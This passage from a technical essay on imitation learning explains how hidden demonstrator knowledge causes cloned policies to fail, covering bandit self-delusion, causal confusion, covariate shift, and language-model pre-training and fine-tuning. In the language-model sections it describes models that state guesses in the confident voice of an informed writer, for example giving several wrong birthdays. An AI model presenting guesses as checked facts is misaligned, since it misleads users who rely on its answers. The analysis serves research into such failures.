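| Learner that sees position and step | 100% | 16.7% |
| Learner that sees position only | 87.5% | 18.8% |

Without the time limit, the last learner would also match the demonstrators' average number of visits to each position, as the 2022 theorem requires, and would take the same two steps on average. But its walks vary more in length, so some exceed the limit.

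A method that compares occupancy measures would not detect the learner's extra turns. Ho and Ermon cite a theorem that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, but this is true only within their set Π. Outside it, the two demonstrators together can have the same occupancy measure as a learner that wanders. Seo and Unhelkar similarly observe that several models of people's intentions can produce the same state-action frequencies.

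Whether the mixed paths matter depends on what the learner is used for. Suppose each step to the left earns a coin. The demonstrators and the learner that sees the step number both average one coin per run, but the demonstrators earn three coins on one run in six and the learner on one in twelve. That difference would matter to someone who cares about the best or worst runs. The learner would also fall short for anyone who wanted a particular exit, because it matches wishes only by chance, as with the mug and the pen.

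Reproducing whole paths can also take far more data than matching frequencies. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) constructs a problem with S states and H steps in which the demonstrator's last action may depend on everything that happened before. In this problem, (S − 1)^(H−1) − 1 demonstrations are too few for any learning algorithm to match the distribution of paths. For 11 states and 7 steps, that is 999,999 demonstrations. This is one reason theorists prefer to match frequencies, although the problem is a worst case and two people with fixed habits are much easier to learn from.

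### Demonstrators that see what the learner sees

Many imitation-learning experiments can't expose the assumption because their demonstrator satisfies it by construction. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. For each task, they trained a policy by reinforcement learning on the true cost function and recorded it as the demonstrator. That policy was a member of Π. It chose its actions from the same state variables that the learner later received, and it had no memory or changing preferences, such as for a particular way of walking. GAIL reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance for almost every task and amount of data. These results are good evidence about learning from few demonstrations, but they don't show how GAIL handles hidden intentions, because the demonstrator had none (θ was empty).

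Ross and colleagues came closer to the problem when they trained a learner to play the video game Super Mario Bros. Their demonstrator was a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the exact consequences of its actions. The learner received 27,152 binary features that described the area around Mario in the last four images, its last six actions and a few other facts. The experiment therefore departed from the paper's own problem statement. The best version of DAgger travelled about 3,030 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. The missing information may account for part of the shortfall, but so may the limits of the learner, which was a set of four linear classifiers, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

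In the racing game from the same paper, a person steered while looking at the screen, and the learner saw the image reduced to 25 by 19 pixels. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the learner no longer fell off the track. A person sees more detail than that and remembers the last bend, so the assumption was false here too, but it did no visible harm. On a fixed track at a fixed speed, the small image probably contained nearly everything that mattered for steering.

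### People as demonstrators

Robots that handle objects usually learn from people who operate them remotely. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) warned that people's actions may depend on the control device, past actions and the course of the episode as well as the current observation. They compared behaviour cloning with a version that uses a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next.

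The demonstrations came from agents trained by reinforcement learning and saved at different stages of their training, from one experienced operator (200 per task), and from six operators of varying skill (50 each). The table gives the percentage of successful runs when the learner receives the exact positions of the objects. The tasks are moving a can between bins (Can), putting a square nut on a rod (Square), passing a hammer from one robot arm to another (Transport), and assembling a frame and hanging a wrench on it (Tool Hang).

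| Task | Demonstrators | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can | trained agents | 64.7 | 68.7 |
| Can | one person | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| Can | six people | 86.0 | 100.0 |
| Square | one person | 78.7 | 84.0 |
| Square | six people | 52.7 | 78.0 |
| Transport | one person | 17.3 | 71.3 |
| Transport | six people | 11.3 | 65.3 |
| Tool Hang | one person | 29.3 | 19.3 |

Memory helped on every human dataset here except Tool Hang, where it helped only when the learner used camera images instead, raising success from 20.0% to 67.3%. On Can and Square, it helped much more when six people gave the demonstrations than when one person did. This fits a hidden intention, since the last few seconds of a run reveal something about who is operating the robot and which approach they have chosen. The learner without memory also did worse with six people than with one, although it had 100 more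 demonstrations.

The table is weaker evidence for a difference between people and machines. The reinforcement-learning algorithm could solve only Can and a simple lifting task, so there are no machine demonstrations for the tasks where memory helped most. On Can, memory added 4.0 points with demonstrations from trained agents and 4.7 with demonstrations from one person, where there was little room for improvement. Memory can also help in ways unrelated to intentions, such as estimating speed from successive positions.

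*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls human demonstrators "inevitably non-Markovian" because, even when they try not to, they draw on earlier observations, latent preferences and other unrecorded information. Its analysis still treats the robot's observations as complete states. A footnote defends this assumption as common and often reasonable with enough camera views, though not exactly true. However, more cameras would not reveal a demonstrator's preferences.

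Many current robot policies use action chunking, which means they predict a short sequence of actions and carry it out before predicting the next. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* uses its left-right demonstrator to show that a stationary policy without memory cannot fully copy such behaviour, even with unlimited data. A policy that predicts chunks can copy it. In the corridor, a learner that copies the frequencies of three-step sequences from each starting position chooses "left, left, left" or "right, right, right", so it never turns round and always gets out. The demonstrator's intention is still hidden, but the learner picks its own direction and keeps to it until the chunk ends. This works when either direction leads out, but not when only one exit is open and only the demonstrator knows which.

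### Causal confusion is a different problem

A cloned policy can also fail when the record contains everything the demonstrator acted on. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images showing the dashboard and the view through the windscreen. The driver brakes for a pedestrian who is visible in the images. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. A network trained on images without the dashboard drives well.

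Suppose the light in each image shows whether the brake was on one image earlier, and a record of 1,000 images contains one 50-image stretch of braking. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong twice, when the driver starts braking and when the driver stops braking, so it agrees with the driver on 99.8% of the images. But a car that follows this rule never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only braking can turn it on.

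In this example the context screens off the driver's intention, and the target equation holds. The guarantee for copying assumes that the learner reproduces P(X | C) in every context, including the rare one with a pedestrian in view and the light off. The network fails to do so in that context, and its own driving then makes the context common. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) accordingly treats causal confusion as a problem of observed confounders. Zhang and colleagues and Kumor and colleagues both distinguish their own work from that of de Haan and colleagues because the demonstrator and learner in the latter have the same inputs.

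Adding variables to reveal a hidden intention can worsen causal confusion, because the learner has more opportunities to pick the wrong variable. de Haan and colleagues added the demonstrator's previous action to the inputs in several simple control tasks and games. The learners then needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or failed completely. In Pong, the learner with the extra input predicted unseen demonstrations better than the one without it, but scored lower when it played.

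A network that receives past observations can infer the previous action from them, even if the engineer doesn't supply it. de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier driving study by Wang and colleagues, which compared networks with and without the car's past positions. The network with the history predicted the demonstrator's actions better but drove worse in a realistic video game. It covered 145 units of distance compared with 269 and had 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Demonstrators usually continue what they were just doing, so repeating the last action predicts almost every step of the record accurately but fails when the demonstrator had a reason to change.

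## Is a record of the past enough when the state is partly hidden?

Ortega expects causal sufficiency to fail in a typical POMDP, where the state is partly hidden, because the demonstrator acts on beliefs that the learner can't see. The record doesn't contain these beliefs, so they are part of θ. However, an unrecorded variable can still be a function of what the learner observes.

### Beliefs as functions of the history

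The demonstrator starts with a belief b₀ about the state. After each action xₜ and observation oₜ, some rule U turns the old belief into a new one:

bₜ = U(bₜ₋₁, xₜ, oₜ)

Substituting the formula for b₁ into the one for b₂, and so on, gives each later belief in terms of only b₀ and the history. If b₀ is the same in every demonstration, the belief is a function of the history alone. A learner that receives the whole history then meets the condition θ = f(C), so the target equation holds even though neither the learner nor the demonstrator knows the state.

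U doesn't have to be Bayes' rule. The history also determines the belief of a demonstrator who always overreacts to the latest observation. The learner doesn't need to know b₀ or U either, as long as it can learn which action follows which history.

Suppose that the prize is an alarm clock, the lids are closed, and nobody tells the demonstrator the arrangement. The clock rings three times before the choice. Because of an echo, each ring independently seems to come from the wrong box with probability 0.2, and everyone in the room hears it the same way. The demonstrator opens the box that most of the rings seemed to come from, so the chance of finding the clock is

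0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

A learner that has heard the same rings opens the same box, so it also succeeds with probability 0.896. Given the rings, the demonstrator's choice adds no evidence about the arrangement, because the rings determine that choice.

Hidden beliefs do no harm if the learner has the demonstrator's whole history and the starting belief never varies. Ortega's claim is therefore right only about tasks where one of these conditions fails, which can happen in several common ways.

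### What the learner's history leaves out

The demonstrator may sense things that the learner can't. Swamy (2022), in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, describes a car whose sensors miss a stop sign that a human driver would see. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) notes that two situations can look the same to the learner but require different actions from a demonstrator that sees the full state. Equally good sensors are not enough, because if the echo misled the demonstrator and the learner independently, the learner would hear as well as the demonstrator but still couldn't work out what the demonstrator believed.

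An engineer can sometimes remove the difference between what the demonstrator and the learner know by giving the demonstrator less information. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) finds, in theory and in experiments with robots and video games, that what the demonstrator knows affects how well a cloned policy handles new tasks.

The demonstrator may also have learnt something before the recording began. A driver who took the same road yesterday may know about a pothole. The starting belief b₀ then differs between demonstrations, so it belongs to θ.

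Finally, the engineer may cut the history to a short window. If the learner can use only the last ring, it doesn't know when the two earlier rings outvoted it. The demonstrator goes against the last ring with probability

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

The learner goes against the last ring with this frequency, but at random, so it succeeds with probability 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.704. The table gives the results for other windows. The results are the same if the window is long enough but the recording started too late.

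| Rings the learner can use | Success expected from the record | Success of a learner that copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.896 | 0.500 |
| The last one | 0.896 | 0.704 |
| The last two | 0.896 | 0.800 |
| All three | 0.896 | 0.896 |

Ortega and colleagues suggest that a truncated history can be a good approximation if it is long enough. The length needed depends on the task. *BPP* (2026) describes a robot that moves handfuls of marshmallows. Without memory, the robot can't tell whether it has just finished the first handful or the whole job.

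Long histories also create practical problems. When the robot in *BPP* received its full history, it sometimes mimed dropping marshmallows with an empty hand, because it replayed the demonstrated sequence regardless of what it currently saw. In *Gated Memory Policy* (2026), policies with 120 past steps did significantly worse than those with 16 or none on tasks that required no memory. *Workspace Models* (2026) describes training on complete histories as infeasible because robot data are usually too scarce. Like the copycat problem, these are mostly failures to learn P(X | C) well from limited data. If the history omits the demonstrator's private knowledge, the learner has a further problem that unlimited data would not solve.

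### Two updates of the same belief

Suppose that θ stays the same throughout a run and that only the demonstrator knows it. Let hₜ be the history x₁, y₁, …, xₜ, yₜ. When the demonstrator acts, the joint probability is

P(θ, hₜ) = P(θ) × Π_i P(xᵢ | θ, hᵢ₋₁) × P(yᵢ | θ, hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

where Π_i means the product over all steps up to t. Bayes' rule then tells a spectator how to update the belief about θ after each step. The symbol ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1".

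P(θ | hₜ) ∝ P(θ | hₜ₋₁) × P(xₜ | θ, hₜ₋₁) × P(yₜ | θ, hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

When the learner acts, it chooses xᵢ with some probability q(xᵢ | hᵢ₋₁). This replaces the demonstrator's factor P(xᵢ | θ, hᵢ₋₁) in the product. The learner can't see θ, so q is the same for every θ and disappears into the constant:

P(θ | do(x₁…xₜ), y₁…yₜ) ∝ P(θ | do(x₁…xₜ₋₁), y₁…yₜ₋₁) × P(yₜ | θ, hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The two updates differ only in the factor P(xₜ | θ, hₜ₋₁), the probability that a demonstrator who knew θ would have chosen xₜ. The spectator is right to include it. A learner that includes it for its own actions adds false evidence about θ at every step, an error called self-delusion. The learner's correct update uses only the outcomes, however it chooses its actions.

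Each belief leads to a policy for the next action:

P(Xₜ₊₁ | hₜ) = Σ_θ P(Xₜ₊₁ | θ, hₜ) × P(θ | hₜ)

P(Xₜ₊₁ | do(x₁…xₜ), y₁…yₜ) = Σ_θ P(Xₜ₊₁ | θ, hₜ) × P(θ | do(x₁…xₜ), y₁…yₜ)

Behaviour cloning on histories learns the first policy, which conditions on past actions, because the demonstrator chose every action in the training data. More demonstrations only make the estimate of that policy more accurate. The second policy treats the learner's past actions as interventions. Ortega and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws a value of θ from its current belief and acts as the demonstrator would if that value were true. They report that this policy converges to the demonstrator's under broad conditions.

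In the alarm clock game, the two policies are the same because the demonstrator knows only the shared history. The probability of each choice therefore does not depend on where the clock is, and the extra factor cancels.

### Twenty rounds with five arms

Ortega and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a multi-armed bandit game, in which the player repeatedly chooses one of five slot-machine arms and sees whether it pays. The hidden θ is the best arm, which pays with probability 0.75, while each of the others pays with probability 0.25. The demonstrator knows θ but is careless, playing the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1.

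The learner plays for 20 rounds without knowing θ. It has the exact probability model, so training errors don't affect the results. The table summarises the three runs printed for each policy.

| Learner's past actions count as | Run | Times it played the best arm | Of these, in the last five rounds | Payouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Evidence | 2 | 17 | 5 | 15 |
| Evidence | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
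| Interventions | 1 | 14 | 5 | 12 |
| Interventions | 2 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Interventions | 3 | 12 | 4 | 10 |

Two of the three runs that conditioned on past actions settled on a wrong arm. The third settled on the best arm and earned more than any other run because it spent little time exploring. Three runs per policy are enough to illustrate the mechanism but too few to measure how often it occurs. If two of the six runs would have gone wrong under either policy, both would be among the conditioning runs by chance one time in five.

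The first run never recovered because the learner conditioned on its own actions as if a demonstrator had chosen them. A demonstrator is six times as likely to play arm 3 when arm 3 is best as when arm 1 is best (0.6 against 0.1). Arm 3 is three times as likely to give no reward when arm 1 is best as when arm 3 is best (0.75 against 0.25). Combining the two ratios gives 6 × 1/3 = 2, so each time the learner plays arm 3 and gets no reward, it doubles the odds it assigns to arm 3 over arm 1.

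In that run, arm 3 paid in the first round and then failed five times in a row, in rounds 3 to 7. Arm 4, which the learner tried in round 2, doesn't help to decide between arms 3 and 1. After seven rounds, the odds for arm 3 over arm 1 were

Past actions as evidence: (6 × 3) × (6 × 1/3)⁵ = 576 to 1 in favour

Past actions as interventions: 3 × (1/3)⁵ = 1 to 81, or 81 to 1 against

Arm 1 was in fact the best arm.

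### When a wrong belief sustains itself

Twenty rounds don't show whether the deluded learner would eventually correct its mistake. To check, we can assume it is almost certain that a wrong arm is best and work out which way that belief drifts. Under that assumption, it plays that arm with probability 0.6 and the best arm with probability 0.1. Adding log odds is more convenient than multiplying odds.

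Whichever of the two arms it plays, the outcome shifts the log odds away from the wrong arm by 0.75 × ln 3 − 0.25 × ln 3 ≈ 0.55 on average. The false evidence from the learner's own action adds ln 6 ≈ 1.79 when it plays the wrong arm and subtracts as much when it plays the best one. The other three arms do not affect the comparison. The average change per round is therefore

0.6 × (1.79 − 0.55) + 0.1 × (−1.79 − 0.55) ≈ +0.51

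The wrong belief grows stronger on average, so a learner that reaches it may well keep it permanently. Without the false evidence, the average change would be 0.7 × (−0.55) ≈ −0.38, and the learner would correct the belief.

The calculation also works for other bandits of this kind. Let the demonstrator play the best arm with probability p and each other arm with probability e. Let the best arm pay with probability r, which is above 1/2, and the others with probability 1 − r. The wrong belief grows on average if

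p / e > r / (1 − r)

The delusion sustains itself if the demonstrator's choice is stronger evidence about θ than an outcome is. Here the ratios are 6 for the choice and 3 for the outcome. A more skilful demonstrator makes the problem worse, because p/e is higher.

The next table keeps the same demonstrator but varies the outcomes. Its middle column shows about how many plays a learner with the correct update needs to reach odds of 99 to 1 for the best arm over another, counting only plays of those two arms.

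| Best arm pays with probability | Plays needed with the correct update | Wrong belief of a learner that conditions on its actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 229 | grows |
| 0.75 | 8 | grows |
| 0.90 | 3 | shrinks |

Informative outcomes quickly give the learner the private knowledge it lacked, and they can outweigh the false evidence from its own actions.

The original prize-or-frog game is an extreme case. If the arrangement stays the same for 20 turns, opening one box reveals it, and a learner that uses this information finds 19.5 prizes on average. A cloned policy may still fail, because a perfect demonstrator never finds a frog and so never shows what to do after finding one. If the demonstrator sometimes errs, the record includes such examples, and seeing the frog outweighs any false evidence the learner draws from its own choice.

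The gap may not shrink if the outcomes arrive too late or concern something other than what is hidden. When the arrangement changes at random before every turn, the learner discovers only an arrangement that no longer matters. A private preference, such as for a mug or a pen, can stay hidden even when nothing changes, unless somebody reacts to what the learner fetches.

### When the learner catches up

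Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) tested the bandit more widely in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, again with five arms. They varied the demonstrator's error rate and the probability that the feedback after a choice is false, and ran 100 trials of 2,000 steps for each combination. Each of their two learners directly computed one of the two beliefs above. They call the learner that counts past actions as evidence off-policy, because it uses only the demonstrator's distribution, and the other on-policy.

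The on-policy learner matched the demonstrator except when the feedback was false exactly half the time and so carried no information. The off-policy learner matched the demonstrator only in some settings, and a small change in feedback quality or in the demonstrator's error rate could turn success into failure. Where it failed completely, it picked an arm at random and repeated it, which was right in one trial out of five. It succeeded over a wider range of feedback quality when the demonstrator made more mistakes. Both this benefit and the sharp boundary between success and failure fit the inequality above, although Swamy and colleagues added random exploration, which may move the boundary.

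They call the repetition latching. It looks like the copycat problem, and a trained network can have both, but the causes differ. A copycat network has learnt the wrong rule from the record, whereas the latching learner in the bandit has exactly the right rule for predicting the demonstrator but applies it to a history it produced itself.

Their theory gives conditions under which an on-policy learner's average reward per step approaches the demonstrator's as the run gets longer:

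- The history eventually reveals everything about θ that matters for the reward.
- The demonstrator could recover from any single mistake at a limited cost, H.
- The learner can represent a policy that eventually acts as well as the demonstrator, and its error on its own histories falls to zero.

If an error ε remains, the long-run gap per step is at most ε × H. For off-policy learners, the corresponding bound adds up all errors from the first step onwards.

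Swamy and colleagues use the example of a learner near a cliff to prove that this weaker bound is sometimes accurate. At step t, the learner steps over the edge with probability 1/(t + 1). Its error rate falls towards zero, but the probability that it is still on the cliff after T steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1), which also falls to zero. After the fall it receives no reward. The example has no hidden θ, so it shows the harm done by irreversible mistakes, not by self-delusion. A learner is especially vulnerable to such mistakes when θ is hidden, because it has to act at first without knowing θ.

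The guarantee concerns long-run averages, on which any fixed number of early mistakes has a negligible effect. It is therefore no help in a task with a single decision, or in one where the first mistake is the one that matters. In Swamy's stop-sign example, the learner could infer the sign from the other cars slowing down, but only if there are other cars and it notices them before the junction.

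The researchers also trained neural networks to control two simulated robots. The standard versions of these tasks show the learner the full state, so the researchers hid the target speed. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, had to match a speed drawn at random for each run. The demonstrator saw this target, but the learner saw only whether the robot was too fast or too slow. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the target speed was hidden from the learner for the first 200 steps and visible afterwards. The learners received 25 demonstrations of up to 1,000 steps, and the versions with a history saw the last five states and four actions.

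On both robots, behaviour cloning earned less reward with the history than without it, averaged over four training runs. DAgger, in which the demonstrator labels states that the learner reaches, showed no such decline. It eventually predicted the demonstrator's actions on its own runs better with the history than without it. On Ant, every method's error dropped when the target became visible at step 200, and the on-policy methods improved most.

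DAgger received more data than cloning as well as a different type, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the type. On HalfCheetah, DAgger added 180 labelled runs to the original 25. The decline in cloning is stronger evidence, since both cloned policies trained on the same demonstrations. But it doesn't distinguish self-delusion from the copycat problem, and a window of five steps can hold only a small part of a run's information about θ.

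### A context missing only from the record

Guy Tennenholtz and colleagues, in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse situation, in which the record leaves out θ but the learner sees it when acting. This can happen if a company adds a new field to its user data after recording the demonstrations. The learner may also practise in the environment, but without seeing rewards.

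A learner that can see θ may still not know how to act on it. Suppose the record lists only which box the demonstrator opened, and each arrangement is equally common. The learner, which can now see into the boxes through glass lids, tries to match the recorded frequencies of half and half. It can do this by always opening the box with the prize or by always opening the box with the frog. Nobody can rule out the second policy without knowing what the demonstrator wanted.

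Unequal frequencies can help distinguish the policies. If the prize is in box 1 on 70% of turns and the demonstrator opens box 1 on 70% of turns, only the first policy matches the record. But this inference fails if the frequencies may have changed since the recording. A demonstrator who wanted frogs would have left the same record if the prize had been in box 1 on only 30% of turns at the time. Demonstrations can therefore fail to rule out a catastrophic policy after a shift.

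Tennenholtz and colleagues measured the effect in a simulated recommender system, where θ consisted of 20 user features and the learner had 100 demonstrations from an optimal policy. A parameter β controlled how far the distribution of users had shifted. At β = 0, the learner achieved the optimal score. Its performance fell as β increased, and at β = 1, where the distribution was a mirror image of the original, it learned a catastrophic policy. The learner still did well on its training measure because its actions matched the recorded frequencies. The researchers acknowledge that neither user distribution is necessarily realistic, so the experiment shows that a shift can cause severe failure, but not how large the loss typically is.

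Another experiment supports the earlier point that imitation can still work after a shift in variables that don't affect the reward. In a grid of four rooms, the learner had to reach a goal and avoid a mine. The demonstrations left out the positions of the walls, the goal and the mine, which the learner could see when acting. Changing only the distribution of the walls had little effect on its performance. The theory also covers rewards that depend slightly on θ. If ignoring θ changes the reward by at most ε at any step, every policy that matches the record comes within 2ε of the demonstrator's average reward.

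Rewards during practice can resolve the ambiguity. In four simulated care tasks (feeding, dressing, bathing and giving a drink), θ included the patient's size, impairments and preferences, and the learner received a reward for success. Even after a shift, adding demonstrations gave better results than reinforcement learning alone. Correcting for the shift improved the results further in most tasks.

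Tennenholtz and colleagues also suggest recovering θ from the demonstrations, which works best when the sequence of states reveals it. Suppose that θ has two values and that, under every candidate policy, a recorded run makes one value 99 times as likely as the other in the learner's environment. If the shift changed the odds between the two values by at most a factor of 2, that value is still at least 49.5 times as likely in the record. The learner sees θ when it acts, so it can test by practising how well such runs reveal θ. It can't test the limit on the shift this way, so the engineer has to justify that limit from knowledge of how the demonstrations came about.

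## Does the condition hold for language models trained on human text?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its developers first train it on a huge collection of text, mostly written by people, to raise the probability it assigns to each next word. This stage, called pre-training, is behaviour cloning with the writers as demonstrators. A user then supplies the start of a text, called the prompt, and the model continues it word by word.

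Here C is the text so far, X is the next words, and Y is whatever comes back from outside, such as a reader's reply or a search tool's result. θ is anything the writer knew, looked up, worked out or meant that the text doesn't show. Ortega and colleagues also apply their argument to text, and include the writer's emotional state in θ. They add that nobody knows what form θ takes in practice, so developers train a model on the words alone.

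### What a prompt can contain

A prompt screens off θ if it determines everything that informed the writer's choice of words.

| Text to write | What the writer uses | Does the prompt determine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a report that the prompt contains | The report | Yes |
| Product of two long numbers | Mental arithmetic or a calculator | Yes, if the model can multiply |
| A named person's birthday | A reference book | Yes, if the model has learnt the date |
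| The shelf a library book is on today | A catalogue on another screen | No |
| A restaurant review | The meal, and perhaps a payment from the owner | No |

A birthday never changes, so the question determines the answer and a function f exists. The model can't work out f from a pattern, but it can learn the date if the training text includes it. The library book moves, so the same question has different answers on different days, and the model can't learn the book's current location from any amount of old text. If a search tool copies today's catalogue entry into the prompt, the context contains the information the librarian had.

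### A guess in the voice of someone who looked it up

Suppose that a library trains a model on the chat logs of its help desk. Readers ask where a book is, and the librarian checks the catalogue and names one of four shelves, all equally common. The logs don't include the catalogue. The model learns

P(x | c) = Σ_θ P(θ | c) × P(x | θ, c)

The right side describes drawing a value of θ at random from those the context allows, then writing what a person who had seen that value would write. Sampling words from P(x | c) gives the same distribution of text, whatever happens inside the network. The model therefore names a guessed shelf in the same confident words a librarian would use after looking it up.

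The model also copies how often the librarian asks a question or admits doubt. If the librarian asks for more details in 5% of chats, so will the model, even though it lacks the answer in all of them. Its reply doesn't reveal the problem, so an engineer who forgets to supply a source gets a fluent answer instead of an error message. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of such a guess. DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Kalai's birthday, with instructions to answer only if it knew, and gave a different wrong date each time.

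A model that has more information than the writer had makes the opposite error. It requests information it doesn't need, then makes a choice as poor as the writer's. This is usually less dangerous, but it wastes effort and can hide the model's capabilities.

The same mismatch can arise when the context contains all the information. Imagine a bookkeeper who gets one point for each correct sum and pays 0.05 points to use a calculator. The bookkeeper uses it for one sum in ten and does the rest mentally without mistakes. A model copies this habit but gets only 60% of sums right without the calculator. Its average score is

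0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.635

It would score 0.95 by using the calculator every time. A model that never made mistakes would also copy the habit, and would lower its score by using a calculator it didn't need. As in the earlier game with a card and two numbers, θ is a function of the context, but the learner may not be able to compute it. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, counts letters reliably.

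### Generated words as evidence

A wrong guess can also distort later predictions, because the model uses the guess as context. Ortega and colleagues consider a four-word text in which the user writes the first and third words, the model writes the second, and the task is to predict the fourth. A model that treats its own word as if a person had written it draws an unfounded conclusion about θ, as in the bandit game. The user's reply does provide evidence about θ, although its meaning can depend on what the model wrote.

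In the library, let the librarian name the right shelf with probability 0.97 and each wrong one with probability 0.01. A reader at the right shelf overlooks the book one time in ten. The model names shelf 3 at random, and the reader replies that the book isn't there. The probability that it is on shelf 3 after all is

Own word as evidence: 0.97 × 0.1 / (0.97 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.01 × 1) ≈ 0.76

Own word as an intervention: 0.1 / (0.1 + 3 × 1) ≈ 0.03

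In the logs, a reader who can't find the book has usually overlooked it, so the librarian is right to suggest looking again. If a model guesses the shelf at random and then gives the same advice, it sends the reader back to a shelf where the book almost certainly isn't.

Chat systems mark which turns belong to the user and which to the model, but these marks don't guarantee that the condition holds. People or other models often wrote the model's turns in the training examples, and they may have had information that the text leaves out. In that case, the same mark labels an informed writer's words during training and the model's own guesses during use. Ortega and colleagues note that nobody can tell in advance which party will write which words, so a model would have to learn to treat each word both as someone else's and as its own.

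Ortega and colleagues also warn that if generated text ends up in a later training set, training on it would only confirm the model's delusions.

### Retraining on the model's own attempts

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about training on a model's own output. Their first example is a trader who knows whether a share will rise or fall, and so always trades at a profit. A model that learns from the trades without that knowledge is in the same position as the learner in the prize-or-frog game. They suggest a language model could make the same error after being asked who wrote a research paper. If it doesn't know, it might guess "Maxwell", then treat its own answer as evidence and continue as if Maxwell were the author.

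One experiment tested the idea with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five changed between games. The expert knew the whole code, but a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned from records that left out the code. It could learn the ten fixed settings but had to guess the rest. The researchers then had the model play, labelled each attempt with whether the lock opened, and trained the model further on these attempts.

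| Model | Error in predicting whether the lock opens | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the expert only | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Then trained on its own attempts | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Trained without the expert | not reported | 0.05% |

After retraining, the prediction error, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, fell to about an eighth of its previous value, but the model found the code hardly more often. It had learned that its guesses often fail, but it still hadn't learned the five settings. The last row shows that the expert's record was useful despite the delusion it caused.

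This result doesn't contradict Ortega's warning, because the labels came from the padlock. If the researchers had instead added the model's own predictions of success, nothing in the retraining data would have corrected them.

Douglas and colleagues also describe a related problem in which the hidden variable is the writer's or player's skill. In a game of three rounds, the player picks a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, a first heart wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Players who choose at random start with a diamond and win in 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 of games, and start with a heart and win in 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of games. A model trained on these games and asked for a winning one therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time. This is too cautious, because after a first diamond the model would always pick two more and win.

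Training on the model's own wins corrects this gradually. A first diamond now always wins and a first heart wins half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, 2:1 and 4:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining approaches an optimal policy in any finite, fully observed task with a win-or-lose reward, if the starting policy gives every action some chance. For a model moving first in noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the average score from 0.71 to 0.83, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

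The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains assistants on ratings of their own answers, may work partly by reducing these two problems. Their evidence comes from small games, and they list full-scale language models as a next step. A person's rating is also less reliable feedback than a padlock gives, since the rater may not know whether Maxwell wrote the paper.

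### Teaching a model facts it does not know

After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with correct answers. Whoever writes the answers may know things the model doesn't. Several researchers conjectured that training on such answers teaches a model to respond even when it doesn't know the answer.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They asked the model each question many times, varying the example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

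The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and they did little harm until it had learnt them. Across all mixtures and training times, a straight-line formula described accuracy on new test questions well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learnt, as shares of the whole training set. If half the examples are unknown, a model that has learnt only the known half scores about 40.6%, and one that has learnt everything scores 36.4%. The model also got worse at recalling facts it had reliably known. After training on unknown facts alone, it answered 95.6% of questions about those known facts correctly if training stopped early, but only 55.8% if training continued until it had learnt every example.

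*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) also traces hallucination to examples outside a model's knowledge. On the cloning account, the answers in those examples should matter. The model learns to give an answer if the writer looks up every one, and to abstain if the writer puts "I don't know" wherever the model lacks the fact.

Newer experiments suggest a different explanation for the lost facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the study with other models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learnt new facts. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers left out the new facts.

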